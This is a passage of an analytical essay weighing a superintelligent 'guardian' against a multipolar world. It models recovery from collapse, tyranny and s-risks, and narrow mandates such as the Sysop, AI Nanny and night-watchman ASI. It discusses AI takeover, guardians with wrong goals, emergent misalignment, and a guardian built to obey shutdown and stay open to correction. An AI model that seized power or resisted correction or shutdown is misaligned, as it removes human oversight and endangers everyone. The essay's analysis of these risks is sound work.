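| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same or worse, after a war with biological weapons too | Fairly unlikely |

Leftover food and other supplies would keep some survivors alive while they learned to farm or fish. In the mildest case, Rodriguez expects the supplies to last between one and ten years. Inexperience could still be deadly. In the 1840s, the over 100 well-equipped explorers of the Franklin Expedition were stranded in the Arctic and died where the local Inuit lived comfortably. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and many already have the skills they would need.

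Survivors would also live in many separate groups, which makes extinction less likely. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is about one in 3,000. Rodriguez thinks the chance of extinction would exceed 50% only once the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

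Rodriguez's conclusions depend heavily on that independence. A drought in one region won't kill people on another continent, but a hostile AI could hunt down every group, and a germ that persisted in animals might reach them all. The conclusions are therefore more reassuring about nuclear war than about AI. They are also one researcher's judgements, and they do not cover the possibility that survivors stagnate forever or end up in a permanent dystopia.

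If survivors had to start from hunting and gathering, rebuilding might take about 5,000 years. Farming took about 2,000 years to become established in the Near East. In a 2024 study of 23 regions, Wand and Hoyer found that societies typically needed about 2,500 years to grow from early farming to the complexity of a pre-industrial state. Industrialization took perhaps another 500 years, though this step is the hardest to judge because the industrial revolution arguably began only once. People with books and scrap metal might rebuild faster, but they would find less coal and ore near the surface.

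A single recovery may not be enough either, because a rebuilt civilization could invent the same weapons and collapse again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, an online essay, makes this point and suggests that the first civilization to rebuild would probably have usable coal but later ones would not, and that phosphorus for fertilizer might run out by the second or third attempt. If the chance of recovery were 90% every time, humanity would have a 59% chance of recovering from five collapses in a row. If the chance fell by ten percentage points each time, from 90% to 50%, the overall chance would be 15%. In that case, a war that destroys materials would be worse than a plague that leaves them behind, even if both kill the same number of people.

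### Does a single ruler make collapse more likely?

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, the 2026 simulation mentioned earlier, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis compare ten futures. One of them, "Big Brother is Watching", has an autocrat who strictly rations scarce resources. It collapses nearly ten times in 1,000 years, more often than any of the others. This looks like evidence against a single authority, but the simulation is very simple:

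1. Each year, technology improves by a fixed amount and the civilization uses up a fixed amount of resources.
2. The civilization collapses when its resources run out, or earlier if a random disaster strikes.
3. It loses some of its technology and lies dormant for a number of years.
4. It starts again with a fraction of its original resources.

Blanco and colleagues simulated each future 200 times, varying most of the numbers slightly. The "Big Brother" future starts with 400 units of resources. Each year it uses 1.2 units and has a 0.3% chance of disaster. After a collapse, it lies dormant for about 40 years and restarts with 15% of its original stock, or 60 units.

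These numbers practically determine the result. Without disasters, the first 400 units would last 333 years and each later stock of 60 would last 50 years. The civilization would first collapse in year 333 and then every 90 years, for a total of eight collapses. Random disasters bring the average first collapse forward to about year 210 and raise the total to between nine and ten, very close to what the simulation produced. The "Golden Age" future, where power is widely shared, never collapses because it starts with 2,400 units, uses none of them and has no disasters.

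Some of the assigned numbers do depend on who rules. Blanco and colleagues assumed that a civilization under one ruler would keep more of its technology in a collapse than most of those ruled by a few, and recover sooner. They acknowledge that these values are "not based on empirical observation". Scarcity causes most of Big Brother's collapses, and the simulation can't show whether autocracy causes the scarcity.

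No one simulated a single ruler with plentiful resources either. The ten futures come from an earlier paper, also called *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, which combined two types of economy, four types of political rule and two types of society, then excluded the combinations considered inconsistent. Rule by one person was kept only with a scarcity economy and a strict hierarchy. A future in which a superintelligent guardian made energy and food abundant would be very different.

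Every collapse in the simulation also ends in recovery, so none of them counts towards m. The simulation's more useful result is that outcomes usually depended most on how fast a civilization used its resources and how much it had left to restart with. Societies can set aside resources for a restart before any collapse. The Svalbard seed vault in Norway, for example, holds over a million seed samples.

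### Putting recovery into the hazard rate

For disasters that begin with a collapse of civilization, the existential risk is

chance of collapse × (1 − chance of recovery)

If a multipolar civilization has a 10% chance of collapse per century and recovers nine times out of ten, its existential hazard is 10% × 0.1, or 1% per century, which is the value of m in many of the earlier examples. Using 10% for m instead would suggest that a guardian with a 10% establishment risk breaks even after about one century, when it actually takes 11.

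Better preparation for recovery can therefore reduce the existential hazard as much as prevention can. Raising the chance of recovery from 90% to 95% halves the hazard, and so does preventing half of all collapses. Preparations such as storing seeds and printing manuals don't require a world authority.

But an average chance of recovery can obscure which disasters contribute most to existential risk. Suppose the 10% chance of collapse consists of a 9.5% chance of war, from which humanity recovers 95% of the time, and a 0.5% chance of an AI takeover, from which it never recovers. The total existential hazard is still about 1%, but AI accounts for about half of it while causing only a twentieth of the collapses. An authority that prevented only AI takeovers would therefore cut the hazard by about half, even if it prevented no wars.

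The formula leaves out permanent losses that don't involve a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for them. The gradual disempowerment described earlier belongs in that term, and so does most of the danger from a guardian with bad goals. Such a guardian might keep the power stations running perfectly for a million years, so a comparison that counted only collapses would make guardians look far too safe.

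A collapse would also do great harm even if civilization recovered. Billions of people might die, and their descendants might live without modern medicine for 5,000 years. If each recovered collapse is counted as a tenth as bad as extinction, the multipolar civilization's 1% becomes 1.9%. If advanced civilization lasted about 1,000 years before each collapse and took 5,000 years to rebuild, humanity would have advanced technology only about a sixth of the time.

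### Outcomes worse than extinction

So far, extinction and lasting tyranny have counted equally, since both are existential catastrophes. Many people would disagree. 80,000 Hours describes life under an everlasting totalitarian regime as being as bad as extinction or even worse.

Some researchers study "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes three ways such suffering could arise. Powerful agents might cause it deliberately, out of cruelty or revenge. It could be a side effect of other goals, for example if a civilization ran vast numbers of conscious simulations. Or it might already exist in nature, and nobody able to stop it would care enough to do so. DiGiovanni thinks the worst of these outcomes are much less likely than extinction.

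Either world could produce suffering on a vast scale. Rival AIs might torture simulated people to carry out a threat, and a guardian could stop that by preventing the conflict. But a cruel person who captured a guardian would have more power than any tyrant has had. A guardian with slightly wrong goals might also be worse than an AI whose goals had nothing to do with people, because the guardian would try to keep people alive. Bostrom's remedies offer little help to victims who can't emigrate or revolt. By DiGiovanni's figures, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, in a world of many competing states.

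An example shows how much the weight on tyranny can matter. Suppose a multipolar civilization has an existential hazard of 1% per century, and one in 100 of its catastrophes is a lasting tyranny. The attempt to create a guardian has a 7% chance of causing extinction and a 3% chance of producing a lasting tyranny. Afterwards, the guardian has a hazard of 0.01% per century, all from tyranny. The table shows each world's expected loss, counting a 100% chance of extinction as a loss of 100. A weight of 5 means that lasting tyranny is five times as bad as extinction.

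| Weight on tyranny | Guardian, after 20 centuries | Multipolar, after 20 centuries | Guardian, after 100 centuries | Multipolar, after 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 63 |
| 5 | 23 | 19 | 26 | 66 |
| 20 | 71 | 22 | 85 | 75 |

If the loss from tyranny counts the same as the loss from extinction, the guardian is better over both periods. The multipolar civilization becomes better when tyranny's weight reaches just under 4 times that of extinction over 20 centuries, or about 17 times over 100 centuries. Both weights reflect a strong view of how bad tyranny is. If a good future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a weight of 17 makes tyranny worth minus 16. Someone who expects a merely grim dictatorship has no reason to choose a weight that high, but someone who fears endless torture might choose a higher one.

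Giving tyranny a heavy weight counts against the guardian only if the guardian is more likely to produce it. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at 0.3%, by multiplying a 25% chance that technology makes it possible, a 25% chance that someone tries and a 5% chance that they succeed. If tyranny accounted for 0.3 percentage points of the multipolar civilization's 1% hazard per century, the chance of tyranny would reach about 19% after 100 centuries, compared with 4% for the guardian. Giving tyranny more weight would then favor the guardian.

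However, an earlier version of the same article put the chance at about one in 30,000, according to a comment by the researcher David Althaus, who gave a considerably higher estimate for a related outcome. At one in 30,000 per century, the multipolar civilization's chance of tyranny after 100 centuries would be only 0.2%, and giving tyranny a heavy weight would again count against the guardian. Changing this one guess by a factor of about 90 can therefore reverse which option someone who fears tyranny should prefer.

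Some moral views go further and put preventing extreme suffering ahead of preventing extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* argues that preventing extinction makes a future more likely but often does not reliably make that future better. It would count 10²⁵ miserable lives as an s-risk even in a future with ten billion times as many happy ones. Such a future need not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, so someone who puts preventing suffering first may reject a world that is very safe by that definition.

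In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) reaches a similar position by asking when we may impose risks on others. It may be right to drive a badly injured person to hospital a little too fast, although this slightly endangers pedestrians, but it would be wrong to endanger them just to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of large-scale severe suffering.

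A guardian would pass this test only if it reduced the danger from conflict by more than it increased the danger from cruel or mistaken rulers. Its makers would impose that gamble on everyone, including people not yet born. A multipolar world also exposes people to risks they never agreed to, but those who objected would still have some chance of changing course.

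## Would a guardian with a narrow mandate be enough?

People who would never agree to live under a general guardian might accept one with a narrow mandate. It would stop a few named catastrophes, such as engineered plagues, nuclear war and hostile superintelligence, and leave everything else to human politics. Its makers wouldn't have to teach it what a good society looks like. It would need the first of Bostrom's two powers, the ability to block every threat to its supremacy, but little of the second, control over matters such as taxes and territory.

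A guardian with a narrow mandate would be enough only if people could list the dangerous technologies in advance, the guardian could police them without watching everyone, and its mandate stayed narrow.

### From the Sysop to the night watchman

The idea goes back at least to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which describes a "Sysop", a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for the solar system. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they owned, but a command to turn it into something like a laser aimed at someone's house would fail.

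Yudkowsky had two reasons for expecting a Sysop. If many AIs each founded an independent community, one of them would sooner or later be an aggressor, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards will find the ace of spades. (If each AI had a one in 52 chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among 52 independent AIs would be 64%.) If defences were too strong for any aggressor, a ruler could torture trillions of conscious beings behind them and nobody could intervene. Preventing this would make the Sysop's job much wider than it first sounds, because it would have to stop anyone from creating an AI on a home computer and tormenting it. Yudkowsky wanted a well-meaning AI, not its programmers, to decide whether to have a Sysop. If no single entity could be trusted with power, the AI should work that out and choose many independent civilizations instead.

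The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed limits on the guardian's intelligence and term of office. The "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. Its built-in goals would tell it to:

- leave those goals alone, and not raise its own intelligence quickly
- stop any technology that threatened its work
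- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose
- listen to thoughtful people who believe it has misread its goals
- hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

Goertzel's proposed AI would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, so its mandate would be temporary but not narrow. He admits that the 200-year figure is arbitrary and that the AI might misinterpret even the instruction to stay open to correction. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would hold back much greater intelligence forever.

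The barely noticeable superintelligence described earlier comes closer to a narrow guardian, because it enforces only a few background conditions. Bostrom pointed out that it need not try to expand its own powers.

The most detailed recent proposal is a 2025 essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The night-watchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous, is a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft. In the essay, the United States and China might jointly build an ASI that protects countries in a similar way. It would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. The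 major powers would agree on the ASI's duties in writing and check its training for hidden loyalties. The proposal assumes that researchers have more or less solved alignment.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests the "treaty bots" mentioned earlier, which have an even narrower mandate. A treaty bot would not be a guardian, because it could do nothing about anyone outside the agreement.

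### Can anyone write the list?

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". As Bostrom recounts, Leo Szilard was annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If leading physicists had drawn up a list of dangerous technologies that summer, they might well have left out the atomic bomb.

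Ćirković is more hopeful about mapping dangerous technologies in advance. A rough map might be useful in the way a good car mechanic's knowledge is, since the mechanic can't describe every part of a car but knows which groups of parts tend to fail. Ćirković also distrusts anyone who calls the mapping impossible, because similar predictions have failed before, such as Orville Wright's that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. But those failures also show that experts can be bad at foreseeing inventions in their own field. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that even inspectors inside military factories might not reliably detect new kinds of weapon, because nobody knows what those weapons will be.

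A fixed list would also become outdated. Suppose the listed technologies account for 0.6 percentage points of a 1% hazard per century, and that this contribution halves every three centuries as new dangers replace old ones. Even a perfect guardian would then remove at most 2.6 percentage points of cumulative hazard, too little to offset an establishment risk of 3%.

The list could name effects instead of technologies. One reader of the night-watchman essay proposed the category of "self-replicating weapons", which covers engineered germs and perhaps tiny self-copying machines, which don't exist yet. Such a category should go out of date more slowly than a list of particular germs. But the guardian would have to judge what belonged in it, and the wider the category, the more the guardian's makers would rely on that judgement.

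### What it takes to police a short list

Some dangers can be prevented with very little surveillance. Nuclear weapons require large plants, and watching those would be most of what a guardian needed to do. Biology is harder, but Bostrom lists several targeted measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. Governments could license amateur gene editing, check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and make suppliers verify their customers. At present, someone who fails a check in one country can look for another with laxer rules. A narrow guardian could prevent this by applying the same rules everywhere, without monitoring people's homes.

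These measures would fail against a weapon made from common materials, like the "easy nukes" that would need only glass, metal and a battery. For such cases Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI would examine the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately, and he does not recommend the system overall. If it cost about $140 per person a year, the total for eight billion people would be about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1% of world output, and savings on ordinary crime might more than cover it.

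So the money would probably be available. The main drawback is that a system for finding one type of bomb would record nearly everything people did, and whoever controlled it could use the recordings for other purposes.

Bostrom mentions in a note that only people on a list of suspects might have to wear the tags. Suppose 8,000 people worldwide would use an easy nuke, in line with Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual, and that a test identifies 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The list would contain about 80 million people, roughly 10,000 harmless people for each dangerous one, and would still miss 80 people who could each destroy a city.

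Better design could protect some privacy. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which the system works only if several independent parties give permission, and each sees only what it needs. A reader of the night-watchman essay suggested AI inspectors that search widely for one kind of weapon and then have their memories wiped, so that only the official report gets out. Another reader replied that people would have no reason to believe the searches were only for bioweapons, and that governments would be tempted to extend them. Technical safeguards might answer the first objection, but they do little about the second if the same governments can change the guardian's instructions.

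A narrow mandate is therefore most convincing for dangers that depend on rare equipment. Engineered germs are an intermediate case and may become harder to police as the equipment gets cheaper. The night-watchman essay guesses that a superintelligence could detect bioterrorism without much difficulty, but it doesn't explain how.

### Would the mandate stay narrow?

A guardian's mandate could grow for reasons unrelated to greed, even if Goertzel is right that an AI with fixed goals would have no reason to become greedy. People often expect any authority to grow because power corrupts, but he argues that power corrupts because of human psychology.

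A narrow aim can require wide controls. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty aimed mainly at superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that states could enforce it with sanctions and, if other methods failed, with limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, also covers the steps that lead towards superintelligence. Under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This presumption is sensible because waiting for proof could be fatal, but it means the ban covers a whole area of research.

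Better AI methods could widen the mandate further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that advances in AI development might make its controls less effective. If the computing power needed for a dangerous AI halved every year, a limit on computing power would have to be about 1,000 times lower after ten years. Inspectors who began with the largest data centres might eventually have to inspect ordinary offices.

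Even if the guardian's duties stayed the same, its power might have to grow enormously. Goertzel's AI Nanny would keep its own intelligence nearly constant, so it would have to limit everyone else's AI development. The night watchman, by contrast, would keep improving itself so that other people could safely build better AIs.

The essay's list of duties is already long. Besides keeping the peace, the night watchman would stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early, prevent AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent, and block extortion in negotiations. The essay gives good reasons for some of these duties. On space claims, for example, if England had traded its claims in Canada for the rest of the galaxy in 1700, few people today would consider the deal binding. But one reader thought the rule about space was unnecessary and expected world leaders to be reluctant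 to give up so much power.

Keeping the peace also involves political judgement. One reader asked whether the ASI would stop China from sending police to Taiwan, or protect a region that seceded because the government was massacring its people. Any answer, including doing nothing, favours one side. War has been the last resort in disputes between states, so banning it changes what each state can demand in every negotiation.

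However, institutions with narrow mandates sometimes do less than they should. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), nobody has ever carried out the "challenge inspections" that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system. But a guardian could act by itself, whereas states have to start challenge inspections and face the diplomatic consequences.

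Bostrom considers keeping a surveillance system in reserve until a dangerous invention appears, and calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because someone might switch it on for the wrong reasons. Still, designing such a system carefully in a quiet period might be safer than risking that a panicked government builds a worse one after the first attack.

### Comparing three options

Suppose again that the listed dangers make up 0.6 percentage points of a 1% hazard rate, but that this share stays constant. A narrow guardian prevents all of them and adds 0.005% of its own, so the hazard falls to 0.405% per century. What remains includes unlisted technologies and the slow erosion of values through competition, which a guardian could prevent only by regulating much of the economy. The narrow guardian has an establishment risk of 3%. A full guardian has an establishment risk of 10% and a hazard rate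 of 0.01%. As before, these numbers are only illustrative. The chances of survival are:

| Time from now | No guardian | Narrow guardian | Full guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 99.0% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 centuries | 90.5% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| 20 centuries | 81.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| 100 centuries | 36.8% | 64.7% | 89.1% |

According to the break-even formula, the narrow guardian becomes better than no guardian after about 5 centuries, and the full guardian becomes better than the narrow one after about 19. The narrow guardian is therefore the best choice for someone who cares mainly about the period in between.

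That period depends heavily on how much of the hazard the list covers. If the listed dangers made up 90% of the hazard, the narrow guardian would be ahead of both alternatives from about 3.4 centuries from now until about 79 centuries from now. If they made up only 30%, it would be ahead for less than 50 years, a little over ten centuries from now.

The 3% may also be too optimistic. Rival powers would have less to fear from a narrow guardian, so they might be less likely to attack the project. But the guardian would still need the power to defeat any army and any competing AI, and if it had the wrong goals, its written mandate wouldn't restrain it. According to an online glossary entry, *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems of making a fully friendly AI. Goertzel disagrees, because keeping an AI's goals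 fixed while it radically improves itself seems much harder than building one that hardly changes. That is a reasonable defence of the AI Nanny, but it doesn't apply to the night watchman, which has to keep improving.

Narrow goals may be difficult to create. One reader of the night-watchman essay pointed to "emergent misalignment", in which training an AI to behave badly at one task makes it behave badly at others too. Shaping one of an AI's values may also change others, so a night watchman might end up with goals that go far beyond keeping the peace. If establishing the narrow guardian also carried a 10% risk, it would take about 18 centuries to become safer overall than having no guardian, and the full guardian would be safer than the narrow one from the start.

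### Mandates that expire or widen

With a constant hazard of 1%, a narrow guardian that retired after two centuries would not be worth building, because it would remove about 1.2% of cumulative hazard but add 3%. Using it as a stopgap while researchers learned to build a safer full guardian would be worse than waiting with no guardian.

A temporary guardian makes more sense if the danger is high now and will fall later. For a narrow guardian to offset a 3% establishment risk within two centuries, the starting hazard must be above about 2.5% per century. If it starts at the 8.7% derived from Ord's estimates, and the same share of dangers is on the list, the cumulative hazard over two centuries would be about 17.4% with no guardian, 10.0% with a narrow one and 10.6% with a full one. The narrow guardian could then be shut down if the dangers had passed.

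Retiring the guardian has its own dangers. People may have neglected their defences, and under Goertzel's plan an even more intelligent AI replaces the AI Nanny, which could introduce a new establishment risk. The guardian's owners may also oppose its retirement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that the first project to build AGI might become a world government by default, because its lead could let it disarm every other power. Forethought thinks this possibility strengthens the case for explicitly temporary rules that members must renegotiate after some years, like those adopted by the founders of the satellite organization Intelsat.

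Widening the mandate later would keep the list up to date but add another risk. If people turned the narrow guardian into a full one after five centuries, and the change had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, it would take another 27 centuries to offset that risk. Starting narrow and widening later would be better than building a full guardian immediately only if the risk from the change were below about 5.4%. The guardian's record would provide little reassurance. By the rule of three, five centuries without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 60% per century, and good behaviour with a few duties is weak evidence about behaviour with many.

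Much therefore depends on who can change the mandate. The night-watchman essay would require a consensus of the major powers to amend the ASI's duties or retire it. If each of five powers had an independent 90% chance of agreeing to retire a faulty guardian, all five would agree 59% of the time. If four votes were enough, the chance would rise to 92%, but four powers could also give the guardian new duties over the fifth's objection. A charter could avoid this by requiring unanimity to add duties but only a majority to remove them or shut the guardian down. The guardian would have to obey that majority even when it was sure the majority was wrong, and its authority would no longer be permanent.
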